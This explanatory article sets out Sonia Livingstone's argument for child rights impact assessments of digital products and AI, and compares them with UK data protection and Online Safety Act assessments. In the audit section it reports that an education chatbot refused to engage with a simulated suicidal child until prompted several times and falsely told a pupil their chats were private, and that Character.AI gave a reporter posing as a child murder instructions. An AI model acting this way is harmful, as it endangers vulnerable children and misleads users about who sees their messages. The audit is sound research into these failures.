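# Sonia Livingstone's case for child rights impact assessments of digital products and AI

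## What is a child rights impact assessment, and why does Livingstone want digital products to have one?

A child rights impact assessment (CRIA) is a structured process for predicting how a law, policy, product or service will affect children's rights and recommending changes to it. Sweden and Flanders began testing versions of it on government policy in the late 1990s. Since 2021, Sonia Livingstone, a professor of social psychology at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), and several colleagues have argued that the companies and public bodies behind digital services should use CRIAs too. Their proposal covers games, social media, school software, connected toys and AI systems, whether or not they were designed for children.

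Livingstone led the early work at the Digital Futures Commission, a research collaboration that ran from 2020 to 2023. 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns on children's digital lives, hosted and funded the commission, with in-kind support from LSE. Livingstone now directs the commission's successor, the Digital Futures for Children centre, which LSE and 5Rights opened in November 2023, according to LSE's *Launching Digital Futures for Children* (2023). The centre's stated tasks include building evidence for advocacy, so its researchers argue for a policy they also study.

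### The treaty behind the assessment

The standard for a CRIA is the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC), a 1989 treaty that covers everyone under 18. More states have ratified it than any other human rights treaty. It gives children rights to protection from violence and exploitation, but also to privacy, education, play, information and free expression, and to a say in matters that affect them. Article 3(1) requires that children's best interests be a primary consideration in all actions concerning them.

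The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the UNCRC, interprets "best interests" as more than safety. In *General comment No. 25* (2021), on how the treaty applies to the digital environment, the committee tells states to consider all of children's rights when they judge best interests, including the right to seek information and the right to have their views taken seriously. An app that kept children safe by locking them out could therefore still fail to serve their best interests. The committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries before writing the comment. A general comment is the committee's official reading of the treaty. It carries authority with states but does not bind companies directly.

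The state is the main duty bearer, meaning the body responsible for seeing that children enjoy these rights. Lisa Payne, a child policy consultant whom Livingstone interviewed in *Pros and cons of child rights impact assessment for digital decision makers*, says companies are duty bearers too, though perhaps secondary ones because the government signed the treaty.

The committee addresses CRIAs for business in two paragraphs of General comment No. 25, and the second makes the stronger demand. Paragraph 23 asks states to mandate CRIAs for their own laws, budgets and administrative decisions on digital matters, but only to promote them among public bodies and businesses. Paragraph 38 asks states to require businesses to carry out CRIAs and disclose them to the public. Both campaigners for a legal duty on companies and governments that prefer encouragement can therefore cite the comment.

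### From draft laws to digital products

*Child Rights Impact Assessment* (Mukherjee, Pothong and Livingstone, 2021) credits the idea to Michael Freeman, a legal scholar who proposed a "child impact statement" in 1987, two years before the UN adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child. In the late 1990s, British children's charities began writing these statements on bills before Parliament, leaving "rights" out of the name to win over policymakers. Payne recalls that the statements led to some changes in statutory guidance, even though they came from outside government.

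In its General comment No. 5 (2003), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child described a continuous process of predicting how a proposed law, policy or budget will affect children, then evaluating what happened once the measure was in force. The prediction is now called a CRIA, and the evaluation a child rights impact evaluation (CRIE). If the makers of a video app planned to have the next clip start automatically, they would use a CRIA to work out how this might affect children's sleep, play and access to information, and would change the design if necessary. Some months after launch, they would use a CRIE to examine how it had affected children. Governments tend to neglect the evaluation. Payne told Livingstone that governments do not go back to a CRIA once ministers and priorities change, and that officials are unsure how to measure an effect on children's rights.

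The step from government to business came in 2011, when the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights gave every company, whatever its size, a responsibility to respect human rights. To meet it, a company should carry out due diligence, which means finding out what harm it does or might do to people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting on them. The commentary recommends an assessment before major decisions such as a product launch, and again at intervals afterwards, much like the cycle of CRIA and CRIE. But this due diligence deals with harm, while a CRIA also covers benefits, and the commentary lists children as one of several groups whose rights may need particular attention. The responsibility is a standard of conduct, which the UN kept distinct from legal liability.

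The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, applied the idea to digital products in 2018. In paragraph 95 of its recommendation on children's rights in the digital environment, it told states to require companies to carry out regular "child-rights risk assessments" of their digital technologies, products, services and policies. "Risk" is narrower than "impact", and the paragraph does not use the term CRIA. In a 2020 companion volume, the *Handbook for policy makers on the rights of the child*, Livingstone, Lievens and Carr claim that a child-rights risk assessment and a CRIA are the same thing.

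Livingstone also had a part in General comment No. 25. The LSE team worked with the UN committee on the consultation and the drafting, according to LSE's *Children's Rights in the Digital Age*. The charity 5Rights Foundation chaired the steering committee, according to its *Five years of General comment No. 25*. So when Livingstone and colleagues cite these texts in support of CRIAs, they are partly citing their own work. The texts are still official positions, because the UN committee adopted one and the Council of Europe published the other.

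### The argument of March 2021

The report by Mukherjee, Pothong and Livingstone appeared in the same month as General comment No. 25. Taken together with the post that launched it and the design guidance that followed in 2023, their argument runs like this:

1. Children use, and feel the effects of, products that companies build for a general or adult public.
2. Changing a product after launch is difficult and expensive.
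3. One framework of children's rights can join up the separate demands for privacy, safety, security and ethics.
4. Providers should therefore assess the effects on children's rights from the start, and for any product that affects children, including those aimed at somebody else.

The "should" in the conclusion is based on the responsibility that the UN set out for businesses in 2011. Some of the three premises are better supported than others.

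For the first, Mukherjee and colleagues point out that children are often the real users or supposed beneficiaries of services designed for adults, particularly in justice, education and health. They also quote an EU and UNICEF toolkit's remark that no government policy is "child-neutral", and apply it to products. Pothong and Livingstone (2022) gave better evidence a year later in *Child Rights by Design*, which examined 52 products and services that children use, from consoles and smart toys to education software. It noted that many of them, such as a smart speaker, a smartphone or the game Fortnite, are not intended for children. The 2023 guidance, 5Rights Foundation's *Child Rights by Design*, extends the scope to things children never operate, such as cameras in public places and health databases. Such a wide scope creates a problem, because if nearly everything affects children, nearly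 everything needs assessing. The standard process has an early screening stage to decide whether a full assessment is necessary, but a great deal would depend on how honestly companies used it.

The premise about repair costs is the weakest of the three. Livingstone and Pothong state it in the 2023 guidance, not the 2021 report, in one sentence and without figures, and software is easier to alter after release than most goods. A better reason for assessing early is that a late assessment may not change anything. Payne found that officials had compiled many of the published government CRIAs too late in the development of a proposal to affect the decision. An assessment is also likely to come too late if a company already earns money from the feature.

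In the launch post, Livingstone and Pothong present the CRIA as a single framework that can integrate the various "by design" movements. This responds to a real problem. Across the 52 products, providers claimed compliance with 25 different standards and regulations, but with an average of only 5.5 per product, and start-ups told the researchers that they struggled to find their way through the rules. The UNCRC provides one list of rights, including some that privacy and safety rules leave out, such as play. But it doesn't specify which right should give way when two conflict. Designers who advised on the 2023 guidance asked this about protection and participation, and under the best interests principle they still have to judge each case.

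Combining a CRIA with other assessments can also obscure children's rights. Wales and Flanders folded their CRIAs into broader impact assessments, and in Wales, Payne says, considerations of children's rights sometimes became invisible as a result. Livingstone and Pothong instead want privacy and safety to be covered within a children's rights assessment. A company that already has a compliance department may find it more convenient to fold children's rights into a broader assessment, as Wales did.

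Mukherjee and colleagues list ten advantages of CRIAs. The most important is probably visibility, because a CRIA makes people think about children when they otherwise would not, and early enough to make a difference. An assessor also looks for effects that differ between groups of children, including those in vulnerable or disadvantaged circumstances, and treats children's own views as evidence. The list also includes better coordination between departments and proper channels for complaint and redress. Most of these advantages carry over from the tool's earlier use in government. Three of the ten refer to policymaking or public services, and only one to innovation. Mukherjee and colleagues count the lack of evidence on effectiveness among the challenges.

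### Cost, expertise and the missing mandate

A CRIA takes staff time, evidence and coordination, and Livingstone and Pothong concede in the launch post that this seems to have limited its use in both the public and private sectors. Later interviews support the concern, although they were about designing for children's rights in general, not CRIAs specifically. *Global developers' insights into Child Rights by Design* (Pothong and Livingstone, 2025) drew on interviews with 36 developers and seven academics or child rights experts in 15 countries. Most developers, in rich and poor countries alike, described the work as resource-intensive. The head of a German social media start-up planned to do age checks and content moderation by hand while the service was small, because the company could not afford automated tools.

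A Brazilian developer of educational games raised a harder objection, that heavy regulation makes children's products unprofitable, so companies don't produce them and children end up playing and watching things meant for adults. This is a good argument against rules that apply only to children's products, but it has less force against Livingstone's proposal. She would also require a CRIA for general-audience games that children play, so a company could not avoid the cost by removing the word "children" from its marketing.

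People with the right expertise are scarce too. When Livingstone interviewed Payne, British civil servants' training on children's rights consisted of a 20-minute online module. Most of the developers in the 2025 study were unfamiliar with children's rights and with the guidance available to them, and many developers work on children's products only occasionally. Mukherjee and colleagues call for investment in practical tools, templates, worked examples, and training, including university courses for design engineers and computer scientists. Payne is wary of templates. Some officials want a universal list of questions, but the literature on CRIAs favours a model that each organisation builds around its own working practices. That advice suits a government department or a large company better than a small start-up.

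Practitioners also disagree about what a CRIA is. Mukherjee and colleagues needed a glossary of nearly thirty overlapping terms, and at one point they write that a CRIA can and should also take place after the event, which is when a child rights impact evaluation (CRIE) is meant to happen. The UN committee set minimum requirements in 2013. The assessor must use the UNCRC as the framework, consider effects on different groups of children, recommend changes and publish the analysis. These requirements are enough to distinguish a CRIA from a general ethics review, but they don't specify how much evidence is sufficient or how bad an effect must be before a product has to change.

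The last objection is that many countries, including the UK, do not legally require CRIAs. Experience within the UK suggests that a legal requirement makes a difference. The Westminster government has a CRIA template but no formal requirement to use it, and a review by Payne could identify only five CRIAs on government bills between June 2015 and May 2017. In Wales, a 2011 law gives ministers duties relating to the UNCRC, and an official scheme includes a CRIA procedure. The Welsh Government carried out around 260 CRIAs between 2012 and 2017. The two counts cover different periods and kinds of decision, so their ratio means little, but the gap is too large to ignore. A mandate would not guarantee quality, because Payne also found that officials too often treat the CRIA as one more burden and in effect use it to justify decisions they have already taken.

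Mukherjee and colleagues suggest several kinds of pressure in place of a mandate. Investors could make a CRIA a condition of funding for start-ups. Public bodies could write it into procurement contracts, and professional bodies into codes of conduct and design standards. Publicly traded companies could report on it as they report on the environment. The launch post also suggests product labels. Funding conditions would affect young firms, procurement would affect firms that sell to the state, and reporting would affect listed companies. A large private company that sells directly to consumers would face little of this pressure. A reporting requirement for listed companies is also itself a form of regulation.

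The 2021 paper took no position on whether CRIAs should be compulsory. It said nobody yet knew how far market developments or public demand could bring companies to respect children's rights, and how much would require regulation. In the launch post, Livingstone and Pothong wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether a CRIA requirement for innovators would need regulation. This was more cautious than paragraph 38 of the general comment they were promoting.

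Their later findings support legal regulation. In the review of 52 products, Pothong and Livingstone found that companies followed the rules they saw as having "teeth", meaning expensive penalties or barriers to market entry. Providers of 35 products claimed compliance with modern slavery legislation, but none claimed compliance with the UNCRC, though a company may respect children's rights without advertising it. By 2025 Pothong and Livingstone were recommending a "rights-respecting regulatory environment", alongside a business case for children's rights. In a joint letter of March 2026, their funder, 5Rights Foundation (2026), also called on governments, regulators and legislators to hold businesses accountable for making technology that respects children's rights by design and by default.

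## How would a company carry one out, and what does the approach show about AI products?

Mukherjee and colleagues describe a typical CRIA as eight steps, which they took from earlier work, much of it on government policy. Suppose a company wants to add a chatbot to its homework app. It would go through the steps like this:

1. Write a set of core questions that cover all of children's rights. For the chatbot, these would include whether it helps children learn, who can read their messages, and what it does when a child mentions self-harm.
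2. Screen the proposal. This produces a decision on whether a full assessment is necessary.
3. Scope the assessment by finding out what information already exists. The result is a list of the available evidence and the gaps in it, and several departments may have to contribute.
4. Gather the missing evidence and consult children. The company should now have test results, relevant research, and children's own accounts of what they want from the chatbot and what worries them about it.
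5. Assess the likely effects on children's rights, good and bad. The chatbot might help a child who is learning English, for example, but give wrong answers that a younger child can't spot.
6. Look for changes or alternatives that would reduce the harm, and recommend them to whoever makes the decision.
7. Set out when and how to monitor the chatbot after launch. This plan is the basis for the later CRIE.
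8. Publish a child-friendly report, with a non-technical summary, that explains the proposal and the method.

The company does not have to accept any recommendation under these steps. Mukherjee and colleagues quote the European Commission's view that impact assessment aids decision-making but does not replace political judgement. That is reasonable for ministers, who answer to voters, but product managers do not, so publication matters more in a company than in a government. Yet the last step does not specifically include listing the recommendations the company rejected.

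The steps also assume a proposal with a decision date, like a bill before Parliament, but a chatbot's behaviour can change whenever the company replaces the underlying model. Mukherjee and colleagues call the CRIA an iterative process, but the eight steps include no rule for when to start again. A company would have to write its own rule, such as sending every new AI feature back to screening.

Mukherjee and colleagues list eight existing guides that give more detailed instructions. Only three are for companies: a general one from UNICEF and the Danish Institute for Human Rights (2013), and two from UNICEF (2016), one for information technology companies and one for mobile operators. All three are older than the current generation of chatbots.

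### Questions for designers

*Child Rights by Design*, the 2023 guidance from 5Rights Foundation, is mainly for designers but also for executives, marketers and lawyers. In it, Livingstone and Pothong condense the UNCRC into 11 principles: equity and diversity, best interests, consultation, age appropriateness, responsibility, participation, privacy, safety, wellbeing, development and agency. "Agency" means children can decide freely how to use a product, including when to stop. "Responsibility" means complying with the law, providing remedies when something goes wrong, and conducting a CRIA.

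One example is a science and maths game for children aged ten and over. The initial purchase includes five games, and more are available at extra cost. The game's makers would probably consider age appropriateness and development without help, but they might overlook how the game mechanics and data collection affect equity, safety and agency.

The questions for each principle follow the Double Diamond, a model of the design process from the UK Design Council. A team explores the problem (discover), narrows it down to a brief (define), tries out possible solutions (develop) and settles on one that works (deliver). In simplified form, the general questions and those on agency are:

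| Phase | For all 11 principles | For agency |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | What effects might the product have, intended or not? | Can children choose freely when and for how long they use it? |
| Define | Which principles come first in the design brief? | Is there a business model that doesn't exploit children commercially? |
| Develop | What evidence suggests that a feature supports the principles? | Why might children still find it hard to stop? |
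| Deliver | Has the team checked the effects of its chosen design? | Does the design put children's interests ahead of the company's? |

The guidance is most useful on consultation, which the eight steps cover in one line. Livingstone and Pothong distinguish consultation from market research, which looks for a gap in the market, and from usability testing. They want children to be design partners who help define the problem and try out solutions, and designers to tell the children how their views affected the result. Experts and parents can add to what children say, but a company should not turn to them merely because they are cheaper or easier to reach.

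*Child Rights by Design* treats a CRIA as a separate task and does not provide a template for one. Under the principle of responsibility, Livingstone and Pothong tell innovators to conduct a CRIA, and they mention the eight steps in a note as "also relevant". Their own questions do not include a screening decision or require a team to publish its answers. For a procedure, they point to a UNICEF guide for local authorities designing child-friendly cities, which they believe companies can easily apply to digital products. They also let a team choose which principles to prioritise, whereas a CRIA starts from the full range of rights. A games company, for example, could answer the questions on development at length and hurry through those on agency.

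### An audit of five AI tools

Livingstone later applied the same rights framework to AI products from outside the companies that make them. In *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) examined five generative AI tools that children in the UK use for learning: Character.AI, Grammarly, MagicSchool AI, Microsoft Copilot and Mind's Eye. They tested the tools in December 2024 and February 2025, repeated checks that summer, and completed the report in August. 5Rights Foundation funded the work.

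The researchers opened accounts as children and compared what they saw with the companies' marketing and privacy policies. They used Ghostery, a browser tool that shows which companies have trackers on a web page. They also reviewed published research and held a workshop on AI in education with young people aged 14 to 21. They consulted 16 specialists, including teachers, privacy engineers and an investor. They did not watch children use the tools in class. Nobody keeps an authoritative list of the educational technology in UK schools, so they chose the five tools with the help of teachers and other experts, and they describe the results as indicative.

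As well as checking the tools against the Children's Code, the UK's data protection code for online services that children are likely to use, they graded each one on 18 rights or groups of rights from the UNCRC. These included privacy (Article 16), education (Articles 28 and 29), freedom of expression (Article 13), play (Article 31) and the right to be heard (Article 12). The grades add up as follows:

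| Tool | Right supported | Mixed | Right infringed or not realised | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 0 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Grammarly | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| MagicSchool AI | 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Mind's Eye | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

All five tools failed on privacy, protection from exploitation, access to remedies, and helping children to know their rights. They all got a mixed grade for education, the reason schools would adopt them. The totals are a rough guide at best, because a missing complaints form counts as much as a danger to a child's life.

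The most serious problem the researchers observed directly was on MagicSchool AI, a platform with more than 80 tools for teachers and more than 50 for pupils. Teachers said it helped them plan lessons and adapt material for pupils with learning disabilities. But when a researcher posed as a British child with suicidal thoughts, the pupil chatbot gave only American emergency contacts. Later it refused to engage until prompted several times, and it gave UK numbers only after being corrected. The platform did not alert teachers to urgent messages like these. The chatbot also told a pupil that their conversations were private, although the school could read them. Grammarly's chatbot handled a similar test well, giving UK emergency numbers and advising the child to speak to a trusted adult, so MagicSchool AI's poor response to the suicidal messages was avoidable.

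The evidence on tracking is harder to interpret. When the researchers signed up to MagicSchool AI as a 12-year-old, they found advertising and analytics cookies on by default, contrary to the company's privacy policy. Ghostery showed trackers from Amazon, Google Ads and Intercom, which makes customer messaging software. The researchers clicked on Intercom to trace its connections, found erotic and "friend finder" sites, and concluded that adult advertisers were tracking the child. This suggests that Intercom had a tracker on the page and some connection with adult sites, but it doesn't establish that those sites received the child's data. The privacy experts the researchers consulted thought no tool could show accurately where such data goes. In a press release of 10 September 2025, LSE (2025) nevertheless named Grammarly and Character.AI as examples of apps where adult advertisers were tracking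 young users, although the audit traced this connection only for MagicSchool AI. The default cookies are better evidence of a problem, and the company could simply have left them off.

Grammarly, a writing assistant, earned its one good grade for freedom of expression. Independent studies found that it helps people who write in a second language, but most of this research was on university students, and it covered automated corrections more than the newer generative features. The researchers opted out of tracking on a child's account but still found advertising trackers from Google, LinkedIn, Facebook and others. Grammarly had promised not to use data from education accounts commercially. It also markets a detector for AI-written text while warning teachers not to rely on detectors alone. The researchers give a hypothetical but plausible example of a 14-year-old with dyslexia who is accused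 of cheating after using Grammarly to correct an essay.

For Microsoft Copilot, which comes with programs such as Word and Teams, the researchers relied on a 2024 data protection impact assessment (DPIA) by SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. Data protection law requires a DPIA before high-risk processing of personal data. SURF found high risks, including made-up personal data and filters that block answers without explanation. The DPIA did not cover risks to children, because Microsoft did not then offer the paid service to under-18s. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it would open Copilot to users aged 13 and over, and Atabey and colleagues found no published CRIA for the change. There were benefits to assess as well as risks, since Copilot can simplify a difficult text or help a pupil plan an essay. Lowering an age limit is one of the easiest decisions to assess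 in advance, because it has a clear date and obviously concerns children.

Mind's Eye got the best grades. Smartbox, an assistive technology company, makes it for disabled people, who use it to create AI pictures by choosing words, with their eyes if necessary. In Scottish research that the audit cites, teenagers with complex needs reported that it let them express their interests and aspirations. The same research described a child who wanted the word "kick", as in kicking a ball, and was frustrated when the software kept suggesting "kill" or "kiss". Mind's Eye works only as an app, so the audit's researchers could not use Ghostery on it. They based its failing privacy grade on Smartbox's general privacy policies.

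Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters and imitations of real people, was mainly for entertainment, and the evidence of its use in education was largely anecdotal. Much of the case against it came from other people's investigations, including a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and a test in which a reporter from *The Telegraph* posed as a child and received instructions for committing murder. But Atabey and colleagues warned that excluding children could restrict their freedom of expression, since some used the characters for creative role-play.

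Character.AI did ban minors soon afterwards. NBC News reported the ban in October 2025, in an article that the American children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) cites. The company was already facing lawsuits, so there is no reason to credit the audit with the ban. A CRIA would have compared the ban with less drastic changes, such as safer characters or limits on use. The audit includes no replies from the five companies, though Atabey and colleagues offered to update it if they heard of relevant changes.

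In their summary, the researchers state that companies largely excluded children's perspectives from the design, governance and evaluation of the tools. Their grading is more tentative, with every tool getting "not enough evidence" on the right to be heard. They found little sign that the companies had consulted children, but a company can do so without publishing anything about it.

### What outsiders can't assess

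Of the 90 grades in the audit, 35 were "not enough evidence", more than any other grade. This is partly because research on such new tools is scarce, and partly because much of a CRIA depends on information and decisions inside the company.

An outside auditor can write the core questions without the company's help, because the UNCRC is public. Screening is straightforward once there is evidence that children use the product. But an auditor can do only part of the scoping and evidence gathering. Auditors can read policies, test features and talk to children, but the company holds the usage records, complaints and internal safety tests. Atabey and colleagues could not find out what share of Mind's Eye users were children. Without this information, an auditor can identify a dangerous answer from a chatbot but can't estimate how many children have received one.

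Mitigation depends most on the company. Outsiders can recommend changes, but they don't know which alternatives the designers considered or why they rejected them. Atabey and colleagues directed much of their advice at public authorities. They asked for an approved list of educational technology, and for CRIAs and DPIAs before anyone introduces a new tool or adds a feature to an existing one. These assessments would cover AI features that companies add to familiar school software without much notice.

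Auditors can monitor a product by repeating their tests, as these researchers did, but they would need cooperation from schools or the company to follow the product's effects on learning or wellbeing. They can also publish failures that a company would rather leave out.

An audit of a released product is closer in timing to a CRIE than to a CRIA. However, a CRIE is meant to establish what happened to children, while Atabey and colleagues mostly examined design and data practices. Some audits look more closely at how providers manage risk. The EDDS Institute told Parliament in written evidence that its audits of ten educational platforms in 2025 and 2026 covered governance, cybersecurity and operational risk management as well as children's rights.

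5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* (2025), to which Livingstone and Atabey contributed, offers those who build or deploy AI a more detailed process than the eight steps. Its nine stages run from preparation to retiring the system, with separate stages for data and for users' complaints. However, upholding children's rights is only one of its nine criteria, which also include safety, fairness and reliability. The code is voluntary, and in the launch announcement, *Reclaiming AI for the next generation* (2025), the charity called on regulators to write its provisions into enforceable standards.

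## How does it differ from data protection and Ofcom assessments?

British law already makes companies assess some of the effects their products have on children, through the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the children's risk assessment. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the latter from many of the services children use. Unlike a CRIA, both have a regulator to oversee them, but neither covers the full range of children's rights.

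### Data protection and the Children's Code

A company must carry out a DPIA before it processes personal data, such as by collecting, storing or sharing it, in a way that is likely to create a high risk to individuals. The company describes what it plans to do with the data and why, and judges whether this is necessary and proportionate. It then assesses the risks to people's rights and freedoms and sets out how it will deal with them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, before going ahead.

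The ICO published the Children's Code in January 2020, and it became enforceable in September 2021, according to Elvy's *Age-Appropriate Design Code Mandates*. Its 15 standards apply even to services designed for adults, if children are likely to use them. One standard is to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which is harder to avoid under the code because the ICO treats offering an online service to children as high-risk in itself. Companies should consider compulsive use, lost sleep and commercial pressure as well as misuse of data, and they should allow for children's different ages and needs. The ICO also expects larger companies to consult children and parents in most cases. Breaching the code is not in itself an offence, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account.

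Because the code builds on the best interests principle, Mukherjee and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a DPIA could be seen as a form of CRIA for products that depend on personal data. They claimed that DPIAs could even serve to enforce CRIAs, but only if children's rights were an integral part of the criteria. Nearly every digital product uses personal data, so DPIAs could apply widely. They would also cover some effects on sleep and play, for instance when an app uses a child's viewing history to pick the next video. But a maths app that teaches a wrong method harms a child's education without misusing any data. The ICO can penalise a company for failing to do a DPIA, but it has no obvious power to penalise bad teaching.

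The ICO has partly met the proviso with a voluntary self-assessment of children's best interests. In the ICO's *Step 3*, a company estimates how likely and how severe each effect on children's rights would be, and combines the two using a matrix from the ICO's DPIA guidance. A reasonable possibility of serious harm counts as a high risk, a reasonable possibility of some lesser impact as medium, and a remote chance of serious harm as low. That low rating is a weakness for a chatbot with millions of users, because a remote chance of serious harm to each child can still mean that many children are harmed.

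The company can also score positive effects by likelihood and extent to estimate the overall benefit. This brings the self-assessment closer to a CRIA than an ordinary DPIA is. However, the step has no rule for weighing a benefit to one right against a risk to another.

Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone have also used the code to examine the five AI tools from their 2025 rights audit. *(Un)fairness by design*, a 2026 MediaLaws summary of this work, which is still in progress, reports that none of the tools fully conformed to the 15 standards. As in the rights audit, advertising or analytics cookies undermined some companies' privacy claims. The researchers also criticised vague data-sharing practices and consent screens that nudged users to accept tracking. Default settings and schools' decisions left children with little real choice. Even tools designed for accessibility often lacked clear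 privacy information for children.

For four of the five tools, the researchers could not find enough public information to judge whether the company had met the standard on DPIAs. They had the same problem with 22 of their 75 judgements overall. The companies may well have done DPIAs without publishing them, which the law allows. In their key to the results, the researchers also treat failing a standard as a violation of data protection law. This goes too far, because the code is guidance on how to comply with the law, and the ICO or a court decides whether a company has broken the law.

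The researchers' legal argument is more ambitious than the audit. Data protection law requires companies to process data fairly, which people often interpret as a ban on discriminatory, misleading or harmful uses. Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone argue that fairness should require evidence that a product's data practices and design actively support children's rights. If the ICO accepted this, it could demand something close to a CRIA under existing law, though only for products that use personal data.

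### Ofcom's two assessments

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. The act applies to "user-to-user" services, where people can share content with one another, and to search services. Providers of both must start with a children's access assessment. Ofcom offers an online tool that takes them through it:

1. Decide whether children can get into the service. The provider can answer no only if it has highly effective age checks, such as matching a user to photo ID, and uses them to keep children out. Asking users to declare their own age is not enough.
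2. If children can get in, decide whether a significant number of them use the service, or whether it is likely to attract a significant number. Either is enough for the service to count as one that children are likely to use.
3. Keep a written record. A provider that concludes children are unlikely to use the service must repeat the assessment every year, or sooner in some circumstances. Otherwise it must go on to a children's risk assessment.

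This serves the same purpose as the screening step in a CRIA, but companies have less freedom to choose the answer that suits them. A company can't rule out child users just by writing "adults only" in its terms of service. Without proper age checks, it has to show that few children use the service and that few are likely to.

Ofcom's guidance of April 2025 divides the children's risk assessment itself into four steps:

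1. Identify the kinds of content that could harm children. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, gives examples that include bullying, serious violence, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The provider also has to look for harmful content that the act doesn't name.
2. Assess the risk from each kind of content to children in different age groups. The provider uses Ofcom's risk profiles, which link features such as group messaging to particular harms, and its own evidence, such as complaints. It also has to consider features that let adults contact children or that keep children watching.
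3. Choose safety measures, put them in place and record the results.
4. Report the findings within the company, monitor the measures and review the assessment at least once a year.

The act also requires a new assessment before any significant change to a service's design or operation, which the eight steps of a CRIA do not require. Replacing the AI model behind a chatbot could well count as such a change.

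The act defines harm as physical or psychological harm. Providers must have regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy when they choose safety measures, but they don't have to assess what children gain from the service. Before the act was passed, Mukherjee and colleagues described the government's plan for a "child safety risk assessment" as an effort to mandate a risk-based CRIA. They also pointed out that the plan didn't cover online education services. Their description was generous, since an assessment limited to harm leaves out much of the UNCRC.

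### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Eight in ten children in the UK now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). But whether the Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works, however many children use it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the act does not cover a chatbot if:

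- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers; and
- it cannot generate pornography.

A chatbot inside a social network is therefore covered, while a similar one with its own app may not be. The law firm Lewis Silkin described such a case in *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (February 2026). Ofcom was able to investigate a chatbot that people had used to create sexualised imagery and child sexual abuse material because the chatbot was part of a regulated platform. If it had been independent, Ofcom might not have had the power to investigate it.

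Parliament has since given ministers a way to close part of this gap. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* dates to 29 April 2026, lets them extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can generate AI content. Ministers may use the power only to reduce the risks from illegal AI content and from the use of AI for "priority offences", such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. They could make a standalone chatbot's provider assess the risk of illegal content, but the duties listed in the new law do not include the children's risk assessment. A standalone chatbot could therefore show a child material that promotes eating disorders, which is often legal, without breaching the extended rules. The new law also bars ministers from changing the Online Safety Act's definition of harm.

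The new power does not change the position of standalone chatbots until ministers make regulations. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they lay draft regulations first. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) sets out the changes to Ofcom's codes that the online safety minister announced in November. These deal largely with illegal content, including better detection of child sexual abuse images.

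The UK government also plans to restrict children's use of chatbots. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its technology department, DSIT, promised to keep under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and to stop other chatbots offering children sexual role-play. It expected to introduce the first regulations, on social media for under-16s, by the end of 2026 and more by July 2027. These plans would ban particular features, which is simpler to enforce than an assessment but doesn't address problems that ministers haven't foreseen.

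Data protection law does not depend on the same distinction. A standalone chatbot that processes children's data still needs a DPIA, and the Children's Code can apply to it. For this reason, 5Rights Foundation's *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues for stronger enforcement of the code. The charity also wants a planned ICO review to strengthen the code on AI and educational technology, according to its *UK’s Age Appropriate Design Code*.

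### The three assessments compared

The table shows the position for companies in the UK.

| | CRIA | DPIA, with the Children's Code | Ofcom's children's risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Legal duty, enforced by the ICO | Legal duty, enforced by Ofcom |
| Trigger | A proposal that may affect children, directly or indirectly | High-risk use of personal data, including online services for children | A user-to-user or search service that children are likely to use |
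| Rights or harms | All rights in the UNCRC | Risks to rights and freedoms from the use of data | Physical or psychological harm from content, and features that increase it |
| Benefits | Included | Relevant to whether the processing is proportionate; scored in the ICO's voluntary self-assessment | Not included |
| Consultation with children | An integral part | Where appropriate; the ICO expects it of larger companies in most cases | One possible source of evidence |
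| Publication | Expected | Not required | Record available to Ofcom; the largest services must publish a summary |
| Maximum penalty | None | £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for failing to do a DPIA; £17.5 million or 4% for breaching data protection principles | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |

Each percentage applies if it comes to more than the fixed sum.

### An illustrative example: a homework tutor

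An example shows how much the three assessments would differ. Suppose a company sells families an AI homework tutor for children aged 11 to 16. The tutor explains problems, marks answers and builds a profile of each pupil's weak points. Pupils can message the tutor through a chat feature and share its replies with classmates.

For the DPIA, the company would have to justify the profile of weak points and explain why it keeps the children's messages, who else receives them and whether it uses them to train AI models. Under the Children's Code, it would also have to check default settings, tracking, and reminders designed to bring children back to the app. The company could do all of this well and never find out whether the tutor helps anyone learn. It might also overlook pupils who copy the answers and understand less than before, because that problem has little to do with personal data.

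The children's risk assessment would apply because pupils can share content with one another. The company would estimate how likely pupils of different ages were to encounter bullying or self-harm content in the chat. This would include harmful content in any tutor replies that pupils shared, since Ofcom treats AI-generated content shared by users the same as content written by a person. But the company would not have to consider whether the tutor marked some groups of pupils unfairly, unless this led to physical or psychological harm.

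If the company removed the sharing feature, and the tutor could not search the web or generate pornography, the tutor would fall outside the Online Safety Act. Pupils could no longer bully each other in the app, but the company would have no duty under the act to assess what the tutor tells a distressed child in private. The government's planned restrictions might not help either. The culture and media department's *Fact sheet* (DCMS, 2026) states that ministers are not looking to bring dedicated educational platforms under the new rules.

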